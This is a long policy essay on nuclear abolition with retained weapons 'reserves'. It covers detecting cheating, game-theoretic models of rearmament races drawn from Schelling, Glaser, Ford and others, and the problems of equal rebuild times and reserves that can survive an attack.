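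American officials have often judged arms control inspections by whether they would reveal a violation before it became militarily significant. By that standard, inspectors can miss a lot of cheating while arsenals are large. Ford argues that once there are no weapons left, the first one built is significant, so inspectors would have to catch the violation before the cheater had built one.

It is hard to say how much a cheater could extract with ten warheads. The Arms Control Association's judgment that one untested bomb would have little security value for Iran does not apply here, because Iran would get its bomb while several other countries had large arsenals. But the cheater could not be certain that its weapons would work, and it would be threatening countries that still had large conventional forces and would soon have nuclear weapons again. Demanding immediate surrender would be very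 risky. A modest demand, such as that outsiders stay out of a regional war, might be more likely to succeed.

### Defenses that reduce the gain

Schell's own remedy for the window was to let disarmed countries defend themselves against missiles and bombers. A cheater would have to build its force in secret, so the force would be small and untested, whereas the defenders could test their equipment openly and deploy as much as they liked. Keith Payne, an American defense strategist, argued similarly that defenses would reduce what a cheater could gain before its rivals had rebuilt. The Bush administration took up the idea in 2007, with Ford as its spokesman. He said that even defenses a cheater could eventually overcome would provide extra time, and he thought the slow international response to the Iranian and North Korean programs showed how useful that could be.

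Critics of missile defense usually object that it provokes the other side to build more missiles. In *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism*, an attack on President Reagan's plan for defenses in space, Wieseltier (1985) recalled that the United States had reacted to Soviet missile defenses by putting several warheads on each of its missiles. Wieseltier thought Schell's scheme largely escaped such objections because it would build defenses only after disarmament. A cheater starting from nothing could not quickly overwhelm a large defensive system.

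The political scientist Michael Brown raised a more awkward problem in Mazarr's book, which is that the cheater may have defenses too. Suppose everyone's defenses stop eight warheads out of ten. A cheater with ten warheads can then expect to land only two, which makes its monopoly much less useful. But when its rivals have rebuilt ten warheads, they can also expect to land only two, and they would need fifty to land ten. The defenses therefore reduce both what the cheater can gain and what it has to fear from its rivals' rearmament. Brown thought the parties might have to ban defenses so that small rebuilt arsenals could still deter.

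Müller's answer was to keep each country's missile defenses far too small to stop the combined missiles that all the other countries could assemble. This works only if a cheater expects those countries to rebuild and then pool their forces against it. Otherwise, each country would need a reserve big enough to overwhelm the cheater's defenses by itself, at considerable expense. Payne conceded that an agreement could be much harder to reach if some countries had better defenses than others. Missile defenses also wouldn't stop a bomb delivered by van or small boat, as in Waltz's argument.

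### Whether anyone would respond

The rivals might need much longer to decide than the 30 days assumed so far, and the inspectors' evidence might not be the main reason for the delay. David Kay, who led international inspections of Iraq's nuclear program, observed that governments are often reluctant to find violations because they would then have to act. Ford reports that Kay's examples were the Allied inspectors who ignored evidence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars, and the US officials who overlooked China's transfers of weapons technology in the 1990s. Since a violation of a nuclear ban would call for rearmament, Kay expected governments to make heroic efforts not to find one.

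Rebuilding American weapons might set off weapons programs all over the world. Peter Wilson, who co-wrote RAND's "Day After" study, questioned whether any president would order it in response to anything short of an extraordinary threat. A cautious cheater could exploit that reluctance by keeping each step ambiguous.

If the decision took 120 days instead of 30, the window in the first example would double to 180 days. If the rivals never decided, they would not rearm, and the window would never close. The more likely a cheater thought this was, the less the threat would deter it.

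Kay's cases are inconclusive, because the US officials who overlooked China's transfers could rely on a large nuclear arsenal. A government that had given up all its weapons would have more to fear from overlooking cheating. Still, Allied inspectors between the wars overlooked German cheating even though their governments had a good deal to fear from Germany.

Governments could also punish cheating without rebuilding weapons. Perkovich and Acton expect enforcement to begin with a demand that the suspect country explain itself and stop. Other countries could then suspend nuclear trade, cut off arms sales and impose increasingly severe economic sanctions. Some analysts would also have the violator expelled from all international organizations. In the end, other countries could use conventional force to destroy the weapons program or remove the government. These measures are most useful while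 the cheater is still building, when they might prevent any period in which it alone has weapons. If all sides could rebuild very quickly, there would hardly be time to use them.

A treaty could speed up the response by making some penalties automatic. Once inspectors had established a violation, every party would have to stop trading with the violator and investing in it, without a vote. Perkovich and Acton doubt that governments would agree to this. Governments generally want to judge each case before committing themselves, and opposition politicians would warn that their own country might be falsely accused, or punished for rebuilding in response to another country's threat. Countries with large investments in a powerful violator would also worry about retaliation.

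If penalties require a vote in the UN Security Council, any permanent member can veto them. Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, argued that without veto reform the whole process of abolition would reach "a dead end", and Perkovich and Acton endorse his argument. A separate body without vetoes could enforce the nuclear ban instead, but its orders might contradict the Council's. According to Perkovich and Acton, each nuclear-armed country would want to be confident that enforcement would work in the cases that worried it most before it gave up its last weapons. For most of them, those cases involve other nuclear-armed countries, and penalties against those countries would be the hardest to agree on.

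A government might also leave the treaty openly. The others would know at once, so D would be zero. With equal build times, the window would last only as long as the rivals took to decide, 30 days in the example. But the government might already have a secret head start when it announces its withdrawal. To prevent this, Perkovich and Acton suggest forbidding withdrawal by any country that inspectors have found in violation. They also suggest adapting a proposal by Robert Einhorn, a former US official, that countries leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections as intrusive as those in Iraq in late 2002.

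### Countries that fear a stronger army

The threat to rebuild deters a cheater only if it would mind its rivals rearming, and some countries might not mind very much. A country that expects to lose a conventional war against a powerful neighbor may want nuclear weapons to prevent an invasion. If the neighbor then builds them too, the weaker country may still consider itself safer than before, because an invasion has become too dangerous for both. Its protection would last beyond the period when it alone had nuclear weapons.

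Waltz believed that Iran and North Korea had this motive. In 2002 President George W. Bush called them and Iraq an "axis of evil", and then he invaded Iraq. According to Waltz, the other two had to assume that they might be next, and neither could hope to build a conventional army that could stop the United States. An American nuclear reserve would give such a government little extra reason to comply, because it already fears American conventional forces. Supporters of "virtual abolition" hoped to keep the conventional lead, but that lead gives weaker countries a reason to break out.

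Ford thinks this reveals a possible contradiction in the case for reserves. If nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring other nuclear weapons, nobody would want to break out of a world that had none, so there would be nothing to deter. If they are useful for something else, the prospect of rivals rearming will not remove that use. In his remarks on the New Paradigms Forum website, he added that relying on reserves might give some countries a new reason to break out. A reserve cannot stop a quick attack, so a country that feared such an attack might want finished weapons before the crisis came.

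The contradiction is only partial. A country might want nuclear weapons to bully a disarmed neighbor, but they would be largely useless for that once the neighbor could rebuild its own. So a reserve could discourage a cheater that wanted a monopoly while doing little to discourage one that wanted protection. Ford himself says that no one should reject reserves merely because they fail to deter every kind of breakout. O'Hanlon's rules would let a country that wanted protection rearm legally if a major power's build-up were threatening enough.

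### Protecting allies with weapons that do not exist yet

The United States promises to defend many of its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, which strategists call extended deterrence. The promise has always been hard to believe because keeping it could mean losing American cities to protect an ally's. Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank that favors fewer American military commitments, argues that the promise is less credible when the ally's fate is not vital to its defender. Waltz noted that many people doubted the promise even when the United States had many thousands of warheads, and he thought that weapons not yet built would find "no credit abroad".

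Losing the protection of the American nuclear umbrella could undo the ban. According to ChinaTalk's *will everyone get nukes*, President Kennedy predicted 25 nuclear-armed countries by the end of the 1960s, and the umbrella did much to prevent this because allies who trusted it did not need their own weapons. If the ban weakened that guarantee and allies stopped trusting it, some might break the ban and build weapons, mainly to replace the protection they had lost.

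Drell and Jeanloz were more hopeful. In their 2010 paper, which Ford cites, they suggested that countries without a reserve could ally themselves with former nuclear powers that had one, an arrangement they called "plausible and effective". It might work against a slow threat, such as a neighbor that inspectors had caught enriching uranium, because the protector would have months to respond. It would help less if the neighbor could overrun the country in a week. The neighbor would also be less of a threat than it once was, because it would have no nuclear weapons unless it had cheated, so some allies might feel safe enough with conventional help.

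Wilson's question about the president is harder to answer when the threatened country is an ally. The United States would have to restart its weapons plants to protect the ally in a local crisis, and Ford expects several other governments would then rush to restart theirs.

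## Rearmament races and the temptation to strike first

A government that wants a nuclear ban to last may still break it if it thinks a rival is about to. The rival may be drawing the same conclusion from similar reports. Ford (2011), in *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability*, says this is the objection to reserves he has heard most often, and one he has made himself. Losing a race to rebuild could be catastrophic, so governments would want to start early in a crisis, before they knew whether anyone else would. The winner would then have to decide what to do with its weapons while nobody else had any.

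### How two peaceful governments can end up racing

Suppose two rivals have given up their nuclear weapons but each keeps a reserve, and a crisis breaks out between them. Each government must either hold (leave its reserve alone) or rearm, without knowing what the other has chosen. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one of the governments. The values are illustrative and do not come from the strategists discussed here.

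| This government | Its rival | Value if arming alone gains little | Value if arming alone gains a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | 4 | 4 |
| Rearms | Holds | 3 | 5 |
| Rearms | Rearms | 2 | 2 |
| Holds | Rearms | 0 | 0 |

When a government gains little by rearming alone, the crisis is what game theorists call a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a hare and leave the others hungry. Both governments do best when both hold, so neither wants to cheat. But a government that holds while its rival rearms gets a payoff of 0, and it can be sure of avoiding that by rearming.

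Let p be the chance that the rival holds. Holding is worth 4p on average, and rearming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding is at least as good as rearming only when p is two-thirds or more. A government that puts the chance at 60 percent should rearm, even though it would prefer that neither side did.

Suspicion can easily push the estimate below two-thirds. Suppose a government thinks there is one chance in five that its rival is an aggressor who will rearm whatever happens. If that were its only worry, it would hold. But a peaceful rival might also rearm out of fear. If the government thinks a peaceful rival is 80 percent likely to hold, the overall chance that the rival holds is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, and the government should rearm. A rival that can follow this reasoning has more reason to fear that the government will rearm.

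When a government gains a lot by arming alone, the crisis is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept quiet. Rearming is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from not rearming, for any p. Both governments therefore rearm and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if neither rearmed.

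In a stag hunt, a hotline or an extra visit by inspectors might prevent a race by raising each government's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold still from 60 percent to 80. Such reassurance can't prevent a race in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government gains by rearming even if it is certain its rival will hold still. The value of arming alone already accounts for the rival rebuilding later, as Schell expected it would. Whether that value is 3 or 5 therefore depends largely on what a government could do before its rival rebuilds.

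### What a government might do with its first few weapons

Kahn feared that a government with a lead might attack out of something like public spirit. In a 1960 passage that Ford quotes, he imagined that disarmament had broken down and one side had got well ahead, because it had cheated or could rearm faster. That side might feel compelled to perform "a great public service" by stopping the arms race before a balance of terror returned, and the most reliable way to do so would be to stop the opponent.

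Kahn later wrote of a "mobilization war", in which each side tries to out-produce the other, possibly without any fighting. In his 1984 account, the side that mobilized most effectively over a fairly short period could become dominant enough to block its opponent's diplomatic and military moves. If a government expected to win, arming first could be worth 5 to it even if it never meant to use a bomb.

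Schelling described more violent possibilities in 2009. The first government to get a few nuclear weapons might drop them on its enemy's weapons plants, keep building more bombs, and demand surrender as its stockpile grew. It might instead threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy stopped rearming and let in teams to search for its laboratories, experts and hidden fissile material. Or it might try to kill the enemy's leaders and demand surrender from whoever was left. Schelling remarked that governments would do all of these things in self-defense.

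Attacking the plants is probably the most plausible of the three, since a few bombs might be enough if the enemy had only a few plants and the attacker knew where they were. Schelling expected finding the plants to be intelligence agencies' highest priority. The attacker might not need nuclear weapons. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it can win* (2026) reprints passages from Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, in which he wrote that high explosives, commandos or saboteurs could also destroy nuclear plants. He compared the plants to the king in chess, which each player must protect above all else. A government might therefore be tempted to strike before anyone had rebuilt any weapons.

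Schelling worried most about what would happen in a major war. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended. In another such war, governments would know from the first day that the weapons were possible, and he doubted that any of them would accept defeat without trying to build some. He concluded that abolition would create "a nervous world" in which the United States, Russia, Israel, China and six to twelve other countries kept hair-trigger plans to rebuild their weapons. They would hold regular drills and have already chosen targets among each other's nuclear facilities.

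### The comparison with 1914

Critics of reserves often compare a rearmament race with the mobilizations that preceded the First World War. By 1914 the continental powers could call up reservists and move them to the frontier by rail within days, which gave them armies several times larger than they could afford in peacetime. In the passages that Isegoria reprints, Schelling explains that a country took the same steps to prepare for war as it would to start one, so its neighbors could not tell which it was doing. The timetables were also so intricate that stopping halfway was dangerous.

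Russia wanted to mobilize against Austria-Hungary to protect Serbia. It had a plan for partial mobilization that would not threaten Germany, but it could not switch from that plan to full mobilization if Germany attacked anyway. Full mobilization would protect Russia better, but it might provoke Germany into mobilizing too. As Ford explains, Germany's Schlieffen Plan required the army to achieve its main objectives before Russia's large, slow forces were ready. If the Germans waited to find out what Russia intended, they would lose the advantage their plan relied on.

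A government deciding whether to start up its reserve for a peaceful reason is in a position like Russia's. The government may want only to protect itself, but it would take the same steps if it meant to attack. If its rival's war plan depends on destroying the reserve before it produces anything, the rival can't wait for an explanation.

The comparison is weaker on timing, because the armies of 1914 needed only days to mobilize, while most of the proposed reserves would need weeks or months, which leaves more time for talks. Stopping halfway might also be easier, since a half-assembled warhead can stay on a bench, whereas the soldiers and horses of 1914 would have run out of food and water on a halted train. Still, a government that had moved its plutonium out of hiding to begin assembly would have revealed the plutonium's location, and might feel less safe than before if it stopped. Schelling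 described a similar problem with bombers. Those recalled after taking off on a warning landed short of fuel, with tired crews, and were less ready for war than if they had stayed on the ground.

Schelling thought 1914 would have gone differently if the great powers had been islands like Britain. An invader would have had to cross rough water under fire, so waiting would have been safe and mobilizing first would have gained little. Well-protected plants might give countries with nuclear reserves some of that safety.

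### What makes rearming more or less tempting

Small changes in the values can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, or make a stag hunt less dangerous. The next table starts from the stag hunt and changes one value at a time.

| What changes | New value | How likely the rival must be to hold before holding is best |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 67 percent |
| A lead becomes somewhat more useful | Rearming alone rises from 3 to 3.5 | 80 percent |
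| A lead becomes decisive | Rearming alone rises from 3 to 5 | Holding is never best |
| The government is losing a conventional war | Both holding falls from 4 to 2.5 | Holding is never best |
| Its plants can survive an attack | Holding while the rival rearms rises from 0 to 1 | 50 percent |
| A race becomes more dangerous for both | Both rearming falls from 2 to 1 | 50 percent |

The row about a conventional war fits Schelling's greatest worry. A government about to be defeated can no longer accept an outcome in which both sides hold, and that is enough to turn the crisis into a prisoner's dilemma, even if nuclear weapons have become no more useful. A reserve that looked stable through several diplomatic crises might therefore fail in the first large war.

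Protecting the plants helps more than the table shows. It makes holding safer and also reduces what the rival could gain by arming alone, because the rival could not use its first weapons to stop the other side from catching up.

Missile defenses could either weaken or strengthen the temptation to strike first, because a cheater might have them as well as its victims. Ford observes that a likely victim could use them to protect its plants from the first few missiles, while a government planning to break out might expect its own defenses to stop whatever its victim managed to build after an attack. He concludes that there is no general rule for which effect is larger.

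The last row shows that fear of a race can help prevent one. Schelling made a similar point about armed countries when he wrote that a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if it makes the passengers more careful. But the same dangers might make it worse to be caught unarmed. If the value of holding while the rival rearms falls by 1 as well, the threshold goes back up to 67 percent. Schelling thought the world was far more likely to have too little stability than too much.

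### Schelling's conditions for a stable balance

Schelling had written about these dangers in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", a 1962 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that a disarmed world could be more or less stable than an armed one, depending on whether countries' remaining capacities rewarded speed and surprise or made it safe to come second. He thought that closing weapons plants alone would produce stability only by luck, and that governments would do better to design a balance in their readiness to rearm.

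Such a balance would have to meet several conditions. Falling behind in a race should not put a country at a great disadvantage, so that its government could respond calmly to rumors or ambiguous evidence. Each country should have several standby plants and trained teams, spread out so that a small attack could not disable them all. Weapons that can survive an attack and strike back should be easier to rebuild than weapons suited to a surprise attack. Rivals would have less to fear from a well-protected missile force built over several years than from a crash program to load bombs onto long-range aircraft.

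Schelling was less sure that slowing everyone down would help. Governments in a longer race still want to finish first. But a head start of a few days matters less if rebuilding takes a year, and governments have more time to renegotiate before anyone finishes. A government that thinks it can start quickly also has less reason to be confident that it will win. This strengthens the case for a slow reserve where inspectors are reliable.

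The 2009 essay is gloomier than the earlier article but doesn't contradict it, because Schelling was describing a world in which governments had abolished their weapons without first designing a stable balance. He complained that he could not find anyone who had studied the scenarios. He also suggested a way to stop a race that had already begun, which he thought "might, just might" work. The rivals could quickly negotiate a "rearmament agreement" that let each build a small deterrent force, and the inspectors who had been checking disarmament would check the new limits instead.

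An agreement like that would have the best chance in a stag hunt, where each side is rearming mainly because it expects the other to. The inspectors would already know the plants and could show each government how far the other had got. But a government that was two months ahead and expected to use its lead would have little reason to sign.

### When many countries can rebuild

The more countries there are, the harder it is for all of them to keep holding. Suppose a government has five rivals instead of one, and it will get 0 if it holds while any of them rearms. If it judges each rival separately, it must think each one at least 92 percent likely to hold, because the chance that all five hold is then about two-thirds (0.92⁵). The figure rises to about 96 percent with nine rivals, the fewest a country would face in Schelling's nervous world, where at least ten countries have plans to rebuild.

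These figures exaggerate the danger in one respect, since most countries do not threaten most others. Brazil, for example, could rearm without endangering China. But rivalries can form chains. If China started to rebuild, India might follow because of China, and Pakistan because of India, even if nobody had quarreled with Pakistan. Ford imagines many overlapping pairs of rivals, each watching how quickly the others could rebuild, and doubts that such a world would be stable.

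In Mazarr's 1997 book, Brad Roberts wrote about the many countries with latent capacity, and Ford lists "wildfire proliferation" among the dangers of relying on reserves. The fear is that one country's decision to use its capacity, or to turn an ordinary nuclear industry into a reserve, could quickly lead others to do the same. Today, a country that starts a weapons program is far behind the established nuclear powers. After abolition, those powers would have no weapons either, and the country might reasonably hope to be one of the first few to rearm.

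Because latent capacity is spreading anyway, Ford considers whether a deliberate reserve would be the least bad choice for a former nuclear power. A treaty that allowed only a few countries to keep reserves, and left the rest with only the slower latent capacity, might reduce the danger, but it would preserve the inequality Müller objects to.

Competition could also begin long before a crisis. Ford calls this a "racing race", in which each country tries to shorten its rebuild time because it fears its rivals are shortening theirs. Countries might design weapons for quick assembly or make the components in advance. Poorer countries might be tempted to improvise weapons that could be dangerously prone to accidents.

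### Glaser's case against the last step to zero

Schelling noticed in 2009 that hardly any writers in the new disarmament debate openly questioned the goal of zero, and he named the political scientist Charles Glaser as one of the exceptions. In "The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament", published in *Survival* in 1998, Glaser argued that the great powers could disarm safely only if relations between them were already very good. But powers on such good terms would have little to fear from each other's arsenals, so disarmament would gain them little. If relations later worsened, they would be worse off for having disarmed, because they might race to rebuild.

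Glaser returned to the subject in 2008 in "The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited". The title refers to small arsenals, which strategists have long suspected of being less stable than large ones. An attacker has a better chance of destroying a small force completely, and Kahn's worry about hidden weapons also applies. In *Nuclear Disarmament A Critical Assessment*, Glaser notes that supporters of deterrence commonly worry about what will happen as forces shrink.

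This worry applies to the last stage of disarmament more than to the early cuts. *Arms Races and War Initiation* compares several mathematical models of how arms levels affect the chance of war. In these models, near-complete disarmament is always hazardous if countries are secure only when they can inflict painful retaliation. But the models mostly imply that mutual cuts to moderate levels would not make war more likely and might make it less likely. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, judge that the United States and Russia could cut to 500 deployed weapons each and still be able to destroy one another. According to research by George Lewis that they cite, below that level, improvements in missile defenses could start to threaten each side's ability to retaliate.

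Glaser's comparison is persuasive if friendly countries' arsenals really are harmless. Perkovich and colleagues think people and machines make mistakes too often for us to expect deterrence to work without fail for another eighty years. They cite an estimate that even an attack with 18 fairly small weapons, aimed mainly at military targets in Northeast Asia, could kill 2.1 million people within a few weeks. Disarmament would remove the risk of a false alarm leading to such an attack within minutes but add the risk of a rearmament race in a later crisis, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either risk.

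### Whether the winner of a race would attack

Mazarr did not expect a race to end in a nuclear strike. He thought it "highly unlikely" that countries would plan to launch their weapons as fast as they reassembled them. Ford replies that a government's official plans might not matter much once it was ahead. Unless its rival's plants were completely safe from attack, it would have a strong reason to hit them before they produced anything. Ford also points out that advocates of taking today's missiles off alert often argue that governments would launch on warning of an attack even if their stated policies didn't call for it. Mazarr's proposal is close to theirs, so it seems odd that he relies on stated policy.

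In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replied directly to Schelling, accusing him of thinking that a handful of bombs could rule the world. He drew on work by the writer Ward Wilson, who argued that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the Confederacy gave up only when its armies were surrounded and facing certain defeat. Nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but a few of them would do little against an army. Bollfrass also expected the disarmed powers to have a system for using conventional forces to respond quickly to violations. He conceded that governments would have plans to rearm, but said they would weigh the consequences before acting on those plans.

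If Bollfrass is right, arming alone might be worth 3 rather than 5, and a crisis would be a stag hunt. That would be a considerable improvement, but the governments would still need to be fairly confident in each other. His argument about cities also doesn't address an attack on weapons plants. The attacker would want to remain the only country with nuclear weapons, and a few bombs might achieve that even if they couldn't defeat an army.

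Schelling's own essay contains evidence that supports Bollfrass. He counted about eight wars since 1945 in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and that side never used them. The United States accepted failure in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did the same in Afghanistan. Schelling attributed much of this restraint to a taboo against nuclear use. The United States was also the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, and it did not attack the Soviet weapons program to keep its monopoly.

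None of these cases closely resembles the race Schelling feared. The Vietnamese and Afghan fighters were not about to build nuclear weapons, and neither superpower's survival was at stake. In the late 1940s the United States was not at war with the Soviet Union. The closest precedent is the Second World War, when some people in the American nuclear program feared that Germany might get the bomb first, and the United States used its first two weapons against Japan within weeks of testing one. Schelling noted that people still speculate about whether, if Germany had not already surrendered, the United States would have bombed Berlin and demanded that inspectors be let in to destroy the German program. The evidence suggests that a government with a monopoly will often hold back, but it is least reassuring about a desperate war between great powers.

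### Whether partly rebuilt forces would calm a crisis

Bruce Blair, a leading advocate of taking nuclear missiles off alert, expected a rearmament race to become more stable after its early stage. In the book Mazarr edited, he argued that in a crisis some forces would gradually become more ready first. Those forces, together with inactive weapons that an enemy could not destroy, would provide "ballast" while the rest became ready. He added that Soviet forces had apparently raised their alert levels in several Cold War crises without American intelligence noticing, so rising readiness need not alarm anyone.

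Ford called this an astonishing concession. He asked why anyone should take forces off alert or abolish them if having them ready to fire helps to steady a crisis. His reply damages Blair's broader case, but Blair's point could still help someone designing a reserve. Once each side has a few weapons that the other can't destroy, neither gains much by striking, so the dangerous period comes before both sides have them. A treaty could try to shorten that period by having all parties rebuild a small, protected force at the same pace. Schelling's emergency agreement would do much the same.

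Blair's example of the unnoticed Soviet alerts is less helpful for a reserve. A rebuilding effort that inspectors miss may not frighten anyone, but if inspectors can miss one, governments can't trust their reports that no one is rebuilding. Each government would have to allow for secret rebuilding in every crisis, and would be less confident that its rivals were holding back.

### What would count as stable

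A balance of reserves would have to survive crises in which governments fear each other and crises in which one of them sees a chance to win. In *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, Acton (2016) concentrates on fear, looking for conditions under which states would have little incentive to rearm merely because an adversary might. This extends his 2013 definition, quoted by Reppy and Kelleher, that a situation is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to.

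Acton's test fits the stag hunt well, because the only reason to rearm in that game is fear that the rival will. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government will rearm even if it is sure that its rival will not. A balance could therefore pass Acton's test and still break down because one government wanted the gains from arming alone. Designers of a reserve would have to limit those gains as well as reassure the parties.

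Reppy and Kelleher think the narrow definition leaves out too much for a long period of disarmament, when technology and politics are bound to change. They want relations that correct themselves after a shock. They draw a comparison with a 1940s model of economic growth, in which labor and capital had to grow in fixed proportions, so any slip sent the economy into a downward spiral. Real economies are steadier because investors and workers adjust. A rearmament race is more like the model, since each country's response to an alarm gives the others a new reason for alarm. To make it self-correcting, the parties would need responses that reduce alarm, such as an immediate inspection that both governments had agreed in advance to wait for.

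Reppy and Kelleher also doubt that leaders in a crisis would reason as the theory assumes. People tend to dismiss evidence that contradicts their beliefs. A president convinced that a rival was hostile might still believe it was rearming after inspectors found nothing. In the game, he would underestimate the chance that the rival would hold, and might start a race that an accurate estimate would have prevented.

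### Rivalry after disarmament

Bollfrass assumed that the United States and Russia would be on good terms in a disarmed world, because he thought they would never have disarmed otherwise. Perkovich and colleagues are less optimistic, and call the world after abolition "disarmed competition". They ask what would reassure Pakistan about the intentions of Hindu-nationalist governments in India, and how Estonians would feel about relying on a NATO without nuclear weapons for protection against Russia. Many Russians believe that the United States wants to impose a new government on them. Abolishing nuclear weapons would not remove any of these fears, and it might make the weaker side more afraid.

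One such country could be enough to start a race. Suppose Pakistan fears India's larger army so much that it assigns a value of only 2.5 to both countries holding and 3 to rearming alone. It will then rearm whatever it expects India to do. India may still most prefer that both hold, but if it understands Pakistan's position, it will expect Pakistan to rearm and will do better by rearming too. Assurances that India's reserve is idle would not help, because Pakistan is worried about India's army.

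Perkovich and colleagues would therefore begin with the political disputes. They want other countries to ask the nuclear-armed governments, repeatedly if necessary, whether they will promise not to start wars to take disputed territory or impose a change of government. Such a promise, if Pakistan believed it, would make holding more attractive even if neither country's reserve changed. They also observe that each nuclear-armed government calls its own build-up deterrence, but would accuse an opponent doing the same of seeking an advantage for offensive purposes. Governments could easily disagree about reserves in the same way, because a country would use the same plants to respond to a violation as to commit one.

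## Keeping reserves equal, protected and in working order

A balance of reserves can deter cheating only if the parties can rebuild at about the same speed, their plants would survive an attack, and those plants still work decades after anyone last needed them. These aims conflict. Inspectors who confirm that a reserve is no larger than agreed also learn where it is, and a government that keeps its weapons workers in practice may appear to be rearming.

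### Why some countries would rebuild faster

Michael Mazarr thought unequal rebuild times were perhaps the most serious problem with virtual arsenals. The earlier model of the window of advantage shows why. Suppose again that inspectors take 60 days to detect cheating and the other side takes 30 days to decide on a response, but that one country can rebuild in 90 days while its rival needs 180. If the faster country cheats, it has a monopoly for 60 + 30 + 180 − 90 = 180 days. If the slower country cheats, both finish on day 180 and it has no monopoly. The reserves therefore do little to deter the faster country, though they deter the slower one well.

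The clearest known difference of this kind is in plutonium cores, or pits. The United States built its warheads in batches and now inspects and repairs them. Russia takes apart and rebuilds a share of its stockpile each year, so that no warhead is more than 10 or 15 years old, according to US testimony and expert accounts that Ford cites. Russia can therefore probably make far more cores a year than the United States. James Acton and two co-authors remarked in 2010 that this could be "strategically problematic" in a race to rebuild.

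Suppose one country can make 80 cores a year, the capacity the United States has been trying to reach, and its rival can make 800, a figure invented for illustration. The first country would need 15 months to make 100 cores, and the second less than seven weeks.

Some warhead designs are also harder to rebuild than others. American designers packed as much explosive power as they could into small, light warheads so that one missile could carry several. These warheads are hard to copy decades later. One American expert asked Ford whether the aim was to rebuild an F-22 fighter from scratch or "just a biplane". France wanted a warhead it could keep making without nuclear tests, so it tested a simplified design in the 1990s, shortly before it signed the treaty banning them. It might therefore find rebuilding easier than a country with more elaborate weapons. Each country would also have to get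 its missiles, aircraft, crews and communications ready before a new warhead was much use.

Laws could slow rebuilding in some countries. Some American weapons experts doubted that the United States could legally resume underground testing anywhere under its existing environmental and safety rules. A president might waive the rules in a grave crisis, but a government without such rules would not need to. Mazarr worried that legislatures and pressure groups might delay rebuilding in a democracy, while a dictatorship could simply order it. But Perkovich and Acton expect democracies to want a reserve at least as much as dictatorships, because opposition parties would attack any government that agreed to disarm without one. A democracy might therefore pay for a large reserve but be slow to use it.

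### Could a treaty equalize the speeds?

A ban on weapons gives countries no reason to accept being slower to rearm than their rivals, so Ford's "racing race" could continue under it. Kahn used the M-60 tank to illustrate the choice between the best design and one that is easier to produce. The best turret was a single piece of cast steel, but only a few foundries could cast one. A turret made of several pieces would have been somewhat worse, but many more factories could have produced it in an emergency. Governments with nuclear reserves would have a similar reason to prefer heavier, simpler warheads that inexperienced workers could assemble. They might want to develop these designs, and perhaps test them, before they disarmed.

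Countries might also stockpile components. The United States did this in the 1990s when it moved production of neutron generators, which help start a warhead's chain reaction, from Florida to New Mexico. The old plant built extra units to cover the gap before the new one was ready. Such components can be stored almost anywhere, so a stockpile would help a country that cheated as much as a country responding to the cheating.

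Ford finds it very hard to imagine a treaty imposing common technical standards that would leave everyone with similar rebuild times. The parties would have to compare secret warhead designs and military procedures, they would start with very different levels of skill and money, and each would gain by secretly beating the standard. Some writers would also restrict small space rockets and cruise missiles, since a country with plenty of them would have a head start in delivering its weapons. Ford thinks the rules might even have to cover conventional long-range weapons, because a country could use them to destroy a rival's plants. Research would be even harder to equalize. Kahn pointed out that a single experiment might give one side a technological lead.

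Slowing everyone down might not help either. In the example above, the two countries need 90 and 180 days, and the faster one can gain a window of 180 days. If new restrictions double both times, to 180 and 360 days, the window grows to 270 days. If they instead add 90 days to each country's time, the window stays at 180. Slowing the reserves makes them safer only if it does not delay the slower country more than the faster one.

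A less ambitious treaty could equalize things that inspectors can count, such as each party's stored cores and assembly lines. That would not make the parties equally fast at building weapons, but it would limit how many the faster one could build before it had to make new cores.

### More places to hit

Nearly everyone who has written about reserves agrees that they must be able to survive an attack. Schell thought the most important question about a disarmed world was whether any country could defeat or blackmail another by suddenly rearming or by military action. Bruce Blair wanted part of every virtual arsenal to survive even if inspectors failed completely and gave no warning.

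A missile on a patrolling submarine is hard to destroy because an attacker must first find the submarine. Suppose instead that the warhead is in pieces in a storage site, the missile is in a depot and the submarine is out of service at a pier. An attacker can keep the missile out of action by hitting the plant that reassembles the warhead, the depot, the site where crews attach the warhead to the missile, the loading equipment, the port, the submarine on its way out to sea, or the network that coordinates the work. Ford calls these "showstopper" targets. The defender has to protect all of them because the attacker may need to destroy only one.

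Suppose rebuilding has seven steps, each done at a single site with a 90 percent chance of surviving an attack. If each site's survival is independent of the others, the chance that all seven survive is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. With ten armed submarines at sea, each with an independent 50 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 percent. The submarine force is more reliable, even though each submarine is much more vulnerable than each site, because its owner can retaliate with a single survivor, while the reserve depends on every step.

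A second site for every step would raise the reserve's chance from 48 percent to 93 percent. That estimate is optimistic, because an attacker who knows about both sites can use the same method on each. Duplication is also expensive, and the United States has mostly moved in the opposite direction, from 15 sites doing nuclear weapons work in 1980 to eight by 2005. Weapons designers told Ford that even a very simple conventional attack on the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles and takes apart American warheads, would cripple the whole system at once.

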